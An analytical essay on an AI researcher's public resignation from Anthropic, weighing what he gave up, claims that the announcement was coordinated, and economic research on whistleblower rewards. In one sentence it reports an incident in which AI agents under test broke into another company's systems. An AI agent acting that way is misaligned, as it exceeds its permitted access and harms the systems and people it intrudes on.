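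The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 gives a better idea of what employees feared. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* summarises a New York Times report on nine current and former OpenAI employees who had come together over safety. Kokotajlo and others then signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop punishing employees who raise concerns about risk. It also asked them to drop non-disparagement agreements about such concerns, provide an anonymous way to report them, and accept open criticism.

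Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, compared with two of the seven who had left. The two signatories from Google DeepMind, one of whom still worked there, gave their names.

The current OpenAI employees who signed the letter anonymously evidently saw some danger in being identified, whether dismissal, a stalled career or an unpleasant atmosphere at work. The letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, so the promise about vested shares had not reassured everyone. But signatories give up almost nothing by withholding their names, so even a small worry would be reason enough to do it. The anonymous signatures are therefore poor evidence of how likely retaliation was.

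Joining a public appeal while still employed had probably become safer by July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the call for tools to slow automated AI development. An employer would find it hard to punish so many people. The signatories also accused no particular company, so their letter is weaker evidence of what happens to employees who criticise their employer.

Of the things public leavers may lose, job offers are the hardest to trace. There is no well-documented case of an AI company refusing to hire a researcher because of a public safety warning, but companies rarely explain rejections, so it may happen without being recorded. A known critic may also not apply to companies that seem hostile. The people whose careers suffered most may be little known because nobody interviewed them afterwards.

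The visible cases suggest that a critic can still find work, at least at a rival. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after attacking OpenAI's priorities, and Markov already worked there when he criticised Altman. But Anthropic was unusually welcoming to critics of OpenAI, so their experience is a poor guide to the prospects of Coxon, who criticised both companies. Whistleblowers in other industries have often suffered serious career damage, but many accused an employer of breaking the law, and few had skills in such demand.

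### Personal attacks

Many critics responded to Coxon's resignation with personal attacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said that people from several camps had made Coxon a scapegoat. They went through details of his X account, such as its creation date, and raised personal matters unrelated to his argument.

Lambert is a useful witness because he disagrees with Coxon. He thinks complete human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he thought the episode was very bad for the field. He still judged Coxon sincere and well-intentioned, and he considered the personal attacks useless. He also said that well-known researchers who knew Coxon had defended him, which must have made the attacks easier to bear.

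People who speak publicly when they leave risk having strangers search their old posts for signs of a hidden motive. A researcher who left Anthropic quietly in September 2026 would not have faced this. People who leave to become advocates also have to live with the attention for longer, as Coxon found when an offhand joke about money at Stanford became a public embarrassment.

However, the attacks should count for little in judging his original decision. Lambert wrote that Coxon was "totally unaware" of how far his post would spread. If Coxon did not foresee so large an audience, he probably did not foresee so much abuse. Anyone who does not count his unexpected fame as a reward should not count most of the abuse as a sacrifice either. He could have expected some hostility and a few interviews.

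Someone who resigns after him can foresee both. The two may not cancel out, because people differ in what they can tolerate. A person who enjoys public arguments may find the prospect exciting, while a more private researcher with the same concerns may decide to leave quietly. Personal attacks could therefore make future leavers less representative of worried researchers. The attacks also discourage sincere people as much as insincere ones, so the prospect of abuse, unlike the loss of a share grant, may mostly select for people who can tolerate abuse rather than people who are sincere.

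### Savings and scarce skills

The same loss is a much smaller sacrifice for a rich researcher than for one with few savings. Suppose halving a family's wealth hurts equally however much the family has. Losing $2 million would have cut the wealth of Kokotajlo's family from about $2.35 million to $350,000, which is more than two and a half halvings. For a colleague with $10 million, the same loss would be about a third of a halving. On this measure, the sacrifice Kokotajlo risked was more than eight times as large as the colleague's would have been.

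The calculation leaves out future earnings, which are large for most AI researchers and would narrow the gap if included. But it shows why an observer should consider how much wealth a leaver kept as well as how much they gave up. Coxon still owned his OpenAI shares, so he could probably afford to lose his Anthropic grant more easily than a new graduate could.

As pay at AI companies rises, researchers have more to lose by leaving, but they also build up savings that make leaving easier to afford. New employees with large unvested grants are most affected by the potential loss, while savings help most when someone has been there for years and has been able to sell some shares. A new employee's resignation is therefore usually stronger evidence, although the longtime employee probably knows more about the company.

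Scarce skills reduce the risk of unemployment for both groups. When Ho spoke to Fortune, his company was one day old and unnamed, but it was already attracting heavy interest. He was talking about the economics of the industry, and his case shows the general demand for former OpenAI researchers. A public warning about extinction might put off some of the same backers.

### Legal protection for people who warn

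The law offers some protection to AI company employees who report dangers. The Right to Warn signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Later in 2024, Kokotajlo and Ball proposed new protections as one of four measures to make AI companies more transparent. They modelled the protections on part of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor had vetoed.

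California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars covered AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that their own employer's activities create a specific danger, but they do not need to have seen a crime. Coxon's fear that competition would eventually lead companies to cut corners is a general prediction, so it would probably not qualify.

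The law's protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon had moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, so it is doubtful whether the law would have covered him. Protected employees can take their concerns to California's attorney general, the federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. They do not get the same protection if they go to a newspaper or post on X.

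Even an employee who met all these conditions would gain little financially from the law after resigning. SB 53 addresses retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. An employee who chooses to leave before a vesting cliff loses the shares under the ordinary terms of the grant, which is not retaliation.

SB 53 therefore does more for people who stay and report a problem than for people who leave and warn the public. If employees trust it, those with evidence of a specific danger will have less reason to resign. A larger share of public resignations would then come from people like Coxon, who worry about where the whole industry is heading and have no particular incident to report.

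## The argument that a rewarded and coordinated resignation proves little

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and endured a good deal of abuse, but some critics thought outsiders could learn little from either. They believed advocates had staged his resignation as a publicity campaign, which made it no more informative than an advertisement.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known version comes from David Sacks, a technology investor who co-hosts the podcast All-In. Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026) described him in November as President Trump's former "AI czar" and co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His remarks about Coxon appear in French translation in Ciel voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?*

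Sacks complained that journalists were calling Coxon a whistleblower when he had brought nothing new. He had produced no data, reports or internal documents, only a vague feeling of danger. Sacks also thought the announcement looked orchestrated. Coxon's X account had almost no followers and no earlier posts, yet it reached an enormous audience within a day. The Wall Street Journal published its article minutes before Coxon posted, so it must have had the story under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Sacks doubted that the Journal would normally take such interest in a fairly junior employee, and he wanted to know who had put the two in touch.

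He then named three people who shared the post within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for federal AI regulation; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo had just given a similar warning on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to Sacks, Jaan Tallinn funds all three organisations and co-led an early investment round in Anthropic. Sacks concluded that a close-knit community had planned the whole thing.

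Amuse on X defended Sacks and gave exact times. The Journal's article appeared at 7:46 p.m. Eastern and Coxon's thread at 8:04. Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo were the first three people to share the thread with a comment, two of them within ten minutes. The 14th person to do so, after about 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

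Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had made up his mind before he joined the industry, and was not an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021 and had received the Good Ventures scholarship in 2022, before he worked for any AI company. Goertzel connected this with advice from 80,000 Hours, which has told talented young people to join AI companies and change them from within. He argued that Coxon later chose the best moment to go public, with his network's help. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt", but objected that Coxon and the press had told a misleading story about where those fears came from.

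Neither Sacks nor Goertzel set the argument out in steps, but together they seem to need something like this:

1. Coxon and the critic network coordinated the announcement.
2. The network rewards people who leave AI companies publicly.
3. Coxon expected such a reward.
4. The expectation changed his decision to leave, or what he said when he left.
5. His resignation is therefore weak evidence, both of what he believes and of whether AI is dangerous.

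A researcher could hope for a reward and leave without telling anyone beforehand, or could plan the announcement carefully while expecting to lose by leaving. So although the sceptics' best evidence is for coordination, coordination supports their conclusion the least.

### Who the sceptics are

Most of the people who make this argument are investors, political figures or commentators. DataRepublican writes in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing commentators on X began tracing the money behind AI safety groups soon after Coxon's post. Ough (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Parker Thayer, an investigative researcher, called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. The Stanford Review, a student publication, made a similar case in *How Effective Altruists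 Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

Elon Musk is the only head of a leading AI company among the prominent sceptics. Replying to Thayer, he called the episode a "psy op" and said others had long since laid the groundwork for it. But within days he endorsed an essay in which Dario Amodei called for the companies to slow down together, so he evidently thought the worry itself had some basis. Hindustan Times reported that Jensen Huang, then running the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed Coxon's predictions but said he admired Coxon's courage.

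No current researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to have argued publicly that Coxon left for the rewards. This is weak evidence in his favour. Former colleagues know more than a podcast host about what such a person stands to gain, but many of them share his fears, and others may not want to attack someone they used to work with.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, asked whether the backlash against Coxon was itself a campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments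 had circulated for a long time, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thought Amodei's essay, published four days later, had also contributed.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that work on the industry's behalf. Johnston listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two industry-linked advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also reported that All-In has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action, so Sacks was part of a network much like the one he criticised. Other busy accounts had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard talk of extinction as hype.

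Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so his analysis can't show what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. Posts would also jump after a huge news story even if nobody coordinated them. He established that people with an interest in the outcome were vocal, which is roughly what the Stanford Review established about Coxon's supporters.

Both sides have plenty of money, and Johnston admitted that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, but that by October 2026 political committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force in the midterm elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to one group that campaigns for AI safeguards. On the other side, the newsletter Obsolete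 reported that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI for a sister organisation of Leading the Future.

Each step of the argument needs to be tested on its own evidence. If ties to a funder with a stake in the issue were enough to dismiss someone's claims, readers would have to dismiss Sacks as well as Coxon's promoters.

### Signs of coordination

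Coxon did coordinate with the Journal. How much he arranged with advocates is less clear. According to the Stanford Review, his account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted. Nobody was likely to find the thread by chance within ten minutes, so the first people to share it had probably heard it was coming. They could also have read the Journal's article at 7:46 and looked for him, but they would have had to act quickly.

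By his own account, Coxon also consulted people in the AI safety community after deciding to leave, so some of them knew about his plans in advance. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he suspected Coxon had also asked advocacy groups in group chats, perhaps that morning, to help spread the post, and said this would be normal practice. Lambert called the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign.

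According to Amuse on X, Coxon told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. He could say this honestly if he had only asked some friends to share a post, but not if an advocacy group had planned the announcement with him. Evidence of joint planning would therefore hurt him mainly because it would show that he had misled people.

The sceptics also found the timing suspicious. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, and Sanders cited Coxon in support of it the morning after the resignation. Thayer found this too convenient, although Sacks said he did not think Sanders had planned any of it. The timing may have been a coincidence, because the Stanford Review's own timeline lists so many important events in AI policy that summer that a resignation on almost any day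 would have fallen close to one. Members of Congress introduced two AI bills on 23 July, employees of the AI companies published their letter on 28 July, and on 26 August METR and another research group reported on the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems.

The timing of Kokotajlo's appearance on Rogan's podcast is harder to attribute to chance, because he and Coxon had met before the resignation. Coxon may have known when the episode would come out and picked that day. If so, he wanted a large audience, but so would someone who sincerely thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years. Such a person also has good reason to call a newspaper first and ask friends to spread the word.

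A rough calculation suggests that the planning is only weak evidence of his motives. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that a leaver mainly wants attention, and 90 percent of such people would arrange press coverage in advance, compared with 70 percent of sincere leavers. Learning that the leaver arranged coverage raises that chance to only about 24 percent. These figures are guesses, but the result would be very different only if sincere people rarely planned their announcements, and there is no good reason to think that.

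Obsolete replied to the sceptics that no fake grassroots campaign could collect over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument that advocates didn't manufacture the whole reaction, but it doesn't rule out that they helped start it. Amuse on X identified four of the first 14 people who quoted the thread as working for advocacy groups or a funder. But 14 quotations in 27 minutes is a small start, and most of the audience must have come from people who joined in later, including Musk and others who were attacking the post.

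### Jaan Tallinn's two roles

The claim that one donor paid for all three early promoters is only partly documented. The newsletter Amuse on X listed money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes grants, had recommended for Encode and the AI Futures Project. For Wildeford, the third promoter, it listed a grant to the AI Policy Institute, though it also says that Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network. The two organisations have similar names and aims and may be connected, but the newsletter gives no evidence of this. The grant should not count as money for Wildeford's employer unless someone shows that it went there.

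A few donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, so advocates who have never planned anything together will often share a donor. If Tallinn's money reached 80 percent of the groups likely to share such a post, there would be about a 50 percent chance that three groups picked at random had all received some. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

The Stanford Review relied even more heavily on such ties. Its evidence includes old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, marriages, former flatmates and ex-partners. These connections show that people in the field know each other and hold similar beliefs. They would exist whether or not anyone had planned Coxon's announcement, so they are weak evidence that anyone did.

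Tallinn also has a financial interest in Anthropic. He led its $124 million investment round in May 2021, in which Moskovitz took part. Sceptics see these investments as a motive for frightening voters, who then demand regulation. Regulation costs a start-up or a university laboratory proportionally more than it costs a company with hundreds of lawyers, and investors in an established company such as Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to give up. Sacks thought that the ultimate target was open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run), because a developer cannot recall or monitor a model after releasing it.

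That story is coherent, and companies in other industries have used regulation in this way. But Coxon accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which seems unlikely to help its investors. Whether regulation would benefit Anthropic also depends on the rules. An expensive licence might protect it from smaller competitors, while a pause in the most advanced development would mostly hurt Anthropic and its closest rivals. Encode lobbied for California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

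Tallinn and Moskovitz say they invested for another reason, to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. Outsiders can't verify this, but it would explain why they fund both Anthropic and its critics, since both would be attempts to reduce the danger.

By November Sacks was making a stronger claim about the safety groups. Freedom Bunker quoted him as saying on All-In that Anthropic had been "funding all of them for years". Grants from Anthropic shareholders are not grants from the company, and the company's own $40 million went to a different group from the three he had named in September.

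Some sceptics found it telling that Anthropic did not disown Coxon. Hubinger, who still worked there, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after the thread appeared, and Sacks and his co-hosts thought a normal company would have distanced itself. One co-host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that managers couldn't because many people inside the company believe the same thing. Amuse on X thought he was probably right. If he is, the company's reaction can be explained without a marketing plan and is evidence that its researchers are sincere.

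thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, made a related point against the marketing theory. AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure, and the most worried employees feel they have to resign in order to talk. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising would do the opposite. The argument works better for other companies than for Anthropic, where Hubinger spoke openly and kept his job.

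Even if Tallinn wanted to enrich himself through regulation, that would be his motive and not Coxon's. A sceptic would still have to show that Tallinn's money, or the hope of it, influenced Coxon.

### What Coxon could have expected from the network

The critic network rewards some people who leave, as Kokotajlo's career shows. But some of its groups also help people who stay. According to the Stanford Review, Encode gave organisational support to the July letter from employees of AI companies, so a worried researcher could get its help without resigning.

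If Lambert's guess about the group chats is right, Coxon expected at least a few well-connected people to share his post, which is a real benefit. Goertzel also took Coxon's stated interest in work like Kokotajlo's as proof that he had planned to go into advocacy. But Coxon was answering a journalist after he had resigned, when he had to think about what to do next.

The sceptics' case is much stronger if Coxon spoke to his advisers before he decided to leave. If he decided first, nothing they offered can have caused the decision, although he might already have guessed that they would help. The only evidence for the order is Coxon's own statement, and he would say the same thing if he wanted to hide outside influence.

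Amuse on X asked for the messages that put Coxon in touch with the Journal's reporter, which would show who planned the publicity. Messages from before he decided to resign would be more useful. An offer of work or money, or even a promise to make him well known, would be strong evidence that he expected a reward. A long argument with friends about whether AI was that dangerous would be evidence against this. Neither side has published any of these messages.

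The sceptics also cited Coxon's withdrawal from the All-In podcast, where he had asked to appear, on the morning of the recording. Sacks suggested that he withdrew because he realised the questions would be tough. That may be true, but withdrawing fits poorly with the idea that Coxon wanted as much attention as possible, since the podcast would have given him more.

### Whether a reward changed his decision

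Goertzel's theory raises a different problem from rewards. If Coxon had joined the industry intending to resign publicly whatever he found there, he would have left a careful company as readily as a reckless one. His resignation would then be no evidence about Anthropic, however sincere he was and however much he gave up.

Coxon is unlikely to have been an infiltrator, though the objection would be serious if he had been. He spent about three years helping OpenAI train more powerful models, against a friend's advice. He then moved to a competitor without a public protest, although he considered OpenAI less open about safety than the competitor. If he had planned a dramatic exit from the beginning, leaving OpenAI would have been an obvious opportunity to make one.

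Coxon spent only a week in his safety research role, which was hardly long enough to gain the credentials a schemer might have wanted from it. The move is easier to explain if he was looking for a role he could accept and then realised that he couldn't find one. His resignation also doesn't fit the 80,000 Hours advice that Goertzel cited, which recommends changing companies from within.

Goertzel is right that Coxon's fears predated his job, and newspapers that presented him as an ordinary engineer who suddenly changed his mind simplified his story. His view of how others would respond seems to have changed. He told the Journal that he had assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary, and that AI had progressed in mathematics much faster than he had expected. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence that he lost confidence in that coordination than that he saw something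 frightening inside Anthropic.

A sceptic can argue that he was a committed activist or that he left for the rewards, but evidence for one tends to count against the other. The more firmly he already believed that AI could kill everyone, the less anyone needed to offer him to make him leave.

### Whether a reward changed his message

A person who has decided to leave for good reasons might still exaggerate to please an audience. Sacks noticed that Coxon and Kokotajlo used very similar words to warn that AI could kill everyone. If Coxon discussed his thread with members of the network, they may well have influenced the wording. But such wording was common among worried researchers, and Hubinger used much the same language that evening.

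His answer to Wired also suggests that he wasn't exaggerating. When asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet", which Amuse on X cited as evidence that he had nothing to reveal.

Coxon's most quoted sentence was also easier to check than the sceptics allowed. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade, a claim his colleagues could have denied. Hubinger instead confirmed that he and others believed AI could kill all humans, though his estimate covered a decade rather than the few years Coxon mentioned. Obsolete noted that none of this was news to insiders. Much of the public had not heard it, however, and Coxon's motives for saying it do not affect whether it is true.

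### How much evidence is left

The later steps of the argument are much less certain than the early ones. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that the network rewards leavers. If it does, the observer sees a 60 percent chance that Coxon expected a large enough reward to matter, and if he did, a 25 percent chance that it tipped his decision. Multiplying the three gives about a 14 percent chance that he left because of a reward. Someone more sceptical of the resignation might choose 95, 90 and 50 percent, which gives about 43 percent.

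In the earlier example, an expensive exit raised the estimated chance of a serious problem at a lab from 20 to 64 percent. If we assume that an exit is worthless as evidence when a reward tipped the decision, the estimate stays at 20 percent in that case. The first observer then ends up at about 58 percent and the firmer sceptic at about 45. Both have reason to discount the resignation, but not to ignore it. The assumption also favours the sceptics, because someone whom a modest reward persuades to leave must already have been close to leaving.

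All of these inputs are guesses, and evidence of an early job offer would change them a lot. Until someone produces that evidence, the claim that expecting some help changed what he did rests mostly on suspicion.

Sacks's complaint that Coxon brought no new documents is stronger than his complaint about orchestration. The complaint about documents concerns Coxon's judgement rather than his sincerity, so it would also apply to a researcher who had told nobody and earned nothing.

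Lambert considers Coxon honest but gave a reason to doubt Coxon's judgement. He wrote that many employees of the leading labs, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. This is an impression he shares with friends outside those companies, not a measurement. But if he is right, Coxon and Hubinger could both be sincere yet mistaken for the same reason, whether or not anyone rewarded either of them.

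## What paid whistleblowing shows about rewards and accuracy

The dispute over Coxon depends heavily on guesses about how rewards affect what people say. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of resignations from AI companies, and there have been too few resignations to support a good one. But economists have studied whistleblowers in other fields, mostly in the United States, where the government pays some people who report fraud and officials investigate what they report. This research gives some idea of whether people make more baseless accusations when they gain more or lose less by speaking.

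### Cash awards and corporate fraud

The False Claims Act, an American law dating from 1863, lets private citizens sue companies on the government's behalf for defrauding it. If the suit succeeds, the citizen keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. An employee who reveals that a company falsely billed a public health programme can therefore become rich, while one who exposed a fraud against shareholders in the 1990s usually got nothing.

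Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used this difference in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and searched roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own management or board. Of these, employees exposed 7 of the 17 frauds (41 percent) in healthcare, where the government is a major customer, but only 19 of the 135 (14 percent) in other industries.

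The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although it rests on seven healthcare cases. Healthcare also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to the awards. The economists found that employees did not speak up more in regulated industries generally, and that the number of management layers in healthcare companies did not explain the gap. But a nurse might still object to fraud for reasons that a bank clerk would not have.

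Dyck and colleagues also concluded that the awards had not encouraged baseless accusations, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They counted shareholder lawsuits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. These made up 13 of 30 suits in healthcare (43 percent) and 272 of 471 elsewhere (58 percent). With only 30 healthcare suits, the difference could be due to chance. Law firms also bring shareholder suits for their own reasons, often after a share price falls, so the comparison is weak evidence about employees. If an employee's false accusation led nowhere, it would not appear among the 216 frauds.

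The study is therefore good evidence that money leads people with true information to report it, but it can't be used to estimate how many false reports the same money attracted.

One of its cases shows how little a selfish motive can matter when others can check the facts. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee, plainly wanted to be paid for information that helped expose an alleged fraud at the energy company Dynegy. He had tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then gave information to a professional short seller, who paid him nothing, and asked a newspaper for money, which it refused. A lawyer gave him a small consulting contract, but he couldn't find another job and left his home town after threats and a break-in.

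### Larger awards and the quality of lawsuits

To find out whether rewards attract false claims, researchers need to see the accusations that failed. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a list of 5,138 lawsuits, both successful and unsuccessful, that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. The list leaves out about 2,500 others from the period that were still secret, in many cases while investigations continued.

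Three appeals courts had made these suits more lucrative in their own regions. In 1994, one court limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined. In 2002, another ruled that whistleblowers could recover more than they had first claimed. In 2007, a third allowed penalties far larger than the damage done. The economists compared the change in each region's courts after its ruling with the change in courts elsewhere over the same period.

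| Measure | Change after the rulings |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits filed | 6.9% more |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | 36.5% longer |
| Share of lawsuits the department joined | Up 3.2 percentage points |
| Share of lawsuits settled | Up 3 percentage points |

Dey and colleagues concluded that the additional suits had merit. If the larger awards had mainly attracted opportunists, the share of suits that settled should have fallen.

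That may be too generous, because the rulings could also have changed the outcomes of suits that people would have filed anyway. Suppose a region had 100 suits, of which 18.5 percent settled, the average in the study. After the ruling it would have about 107, of which 21.5 percent, or 23, would settle. The seven new suits could account for the whole increase only if about 65 percent of them settled, more than three times the usual rate. Some of the other 100 suits probably became easier to settle instead. A company facing larger penalties has more reason to pay, and the 1994 ruling directly removed an obstacle to settlement. Similarly, investigations may have grown longer because officials look harder at a case when more money is at stake.

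The safer conclusion is that larger awards brought in slightly more whistleblower suits, with no sign of a fall in quality. An average court received about three of these suits a year, so a 6.9 percent increase means roughly one extra suit every five years.

Most of the suits still failed to produce a settlement. In an earlier summary of their research, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) took a settlement rate of only 30 percent as a sign that cash awards might trigger "many meritless allegations". Two years later they rejected the view that stronger incentives mainly trigger such allegations. The two claims are compatible, because most paid accusations could be weak without larger payments making them any weaker. Some of the failed suits may also have made true allegations that were hard to prove. The overall success rate is needed to judge how far to trust a rewarded accusation, but judging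 how much to blame the reward requires knowing how that rate changes as the reward grows.

Dey and colleagues found no shift toward going straight to the authorities without warning the employer, another effect critics had feared from awards. About 25 percent of employees' suits settled when the employee had complained internally first, compared with about 30 percent when the employee had not. Coxon's conversations with his managers before he resigned may be a sign of good faith, but on this evidence they are not a reason to think his claims are more accurate.

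### Safety complaints when losing a job hurts less

A False Claims Act award goes only to someone whose accusation succeeds, but a worker fired for complaining can collect unemployment benefits even if the complaint was mistaken. The support that someone who resigns might expect from the critic network is closer to unemployment benefits, because it doesn't depend on the warning having come true.

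Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits in the United States rose sharply, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, and officials identified more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. In *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a summary of the same research, the economists estimated that a law fully protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. They also ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had caused more misconduct.

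This is the closest test of whether people's claims are less reliable when they have less to lose by speaking, and the result is encouraging. Officials found more violations, which would not have happened if the additional complaints had all been empty. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos took the increase as a sign that the additional complaints had merit.

However, a rise in total violations does not show that the new complaints were as accurate as the old ones. In a hypothetical case, 100 workers complain and inspectors confirm 40 of the complaints. Better benefits then bring 37 more complaints, of which inspectors confirm 10. Confirmed complaints rise by a quarter, from 40 to 50, but the share that proves correct falls from 40 percent to about 36. So when workers risk less by complaining, their complaints could be slightly less reliable on average and still reveal more real dangers. Anyone who cares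 about the dangers would probably accept that tradeoff.

The outcome also depends on who investigates. Employees trigger more than half of inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). The article examines whether OSHA's response varies with the racial composition of a workplace. If officials take some complaints less seriously than others, the violations they record are an imperfect measure of which complaints were true.

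*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examined injuries, which are harder to miscount, in American states that made it less risky for workers to speak up. These states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of the rule explained 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The study does not isolate the effect of whistleblowing, because the rule also protected compensation claims, and it did not measure how many complaints were accurate.

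### What happens to whistleblowers' careers

People outside AI who expose their employers often suffer serious damage to their careers. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees hid their identity in 10 of 27 cases. In 14 of the other 17, the named employee reported being fired, pushed out or given a much reduced role. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

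The well-known 82 percent figure comes from those 17 cases and is an unreliable guide to what usually happens to whistleblowers. The cases were all large scandals, and some of the people had other reasons to lose their jobs. One, a HealthSouth executive, received a 27-month sentence. Another, a chief executive, left within months of forcing his company to admit its problems and was running a different company within a year.

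Dey and colleagues studied more people and found less damage. Among 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37 percent said their employer had fired them, and only about 20 percent reported no retaliation. The economists also found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. These people took about a year on average to find new work. For 52 percent of them, the next job was at least as good as the old one, while 10 percent had a worse job and 21 percent worked for themselves. People whose careers had collapsed may have been less likely to keep a profile, so outcomes were probably somewhat worse than these figures suggest.

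The economists estimated income by matching 86 whistleblowers with colleagues in similar jobs at the same companies and comparing the neighbourhoods where they lived. After the lawsuits, the whistleblowers lived in areas where the typical income was 7 to 9 percent lower than the comparison would predict, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. Neighbourhood income is only a rough guide to a person's own pay, and the colleagues may not have known about the fraud.

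Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected award of about $140,000, which is an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement multiplied by a payment of about $760,000. More than four in five whistleblowers would therefore receive nothing. Those who did receive an award waited about four years for it on average.

AI researchers have scarcer skills and better job prospects than the whistleblowers in these studies, so neither study is a basis for predicting what will happen to Coxon. Many of those whistleblowers also wanted to keep the jobs they lost, whereas someone who resigns has chosen to leave. But the studies show why people who know about wrongdoing may need support before they will speak. A reward may encourage them by making the loss bearable, even if it doesn't make whistleblowing profitable.

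### The case against paying informants

In July 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament against paying people who report financial wrongdoing. They had looked at the American programmes and found no evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried that people might lure colleagues into breaking the law in order to report them, and that a court might distrust a witness who stood to profit from a conviction.

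The worry about witnesses is much like the sceptics' complaint about AI resignations, but a court can often overcome such doubts with documents or other witnesses.

Other critics have argued that paid whistleblowers may be seeking revenge or may honestly misjudge what they have seen. Dyck and colleagues listed vengeance as a possible motive in three of their 17 named cases, including Beatty's. All three helped expose frauds that remained after the economists filtered out weak cases, so a vengeful person can be right. Because of that filtering, the study cannot show how often vengeful people are wrong.

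The British regulators wrote before the two studies with the best evidence on quality appeared. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed more recent research on reward programmes and called it "rather encouraging". Some of that research concerns deterrence. According to Chicago Booth, a researcher named Lee found that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent, and that a federal programme that pays for tips about securities fraud had a similar effect. This would be surprising if most tips had little to do with actual fraud, because honest companies would then have almost as much to fear as dishonest ones.

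British policy has since moved toward payment in at least one area. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced awards of 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects in large cases. By contrast, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive does not require member states to offer rewards, as Dey and colleagues noted. The British scheme pays only after officials have recovered money, so it is not an endorsement of rewarding people for an accusation alone.

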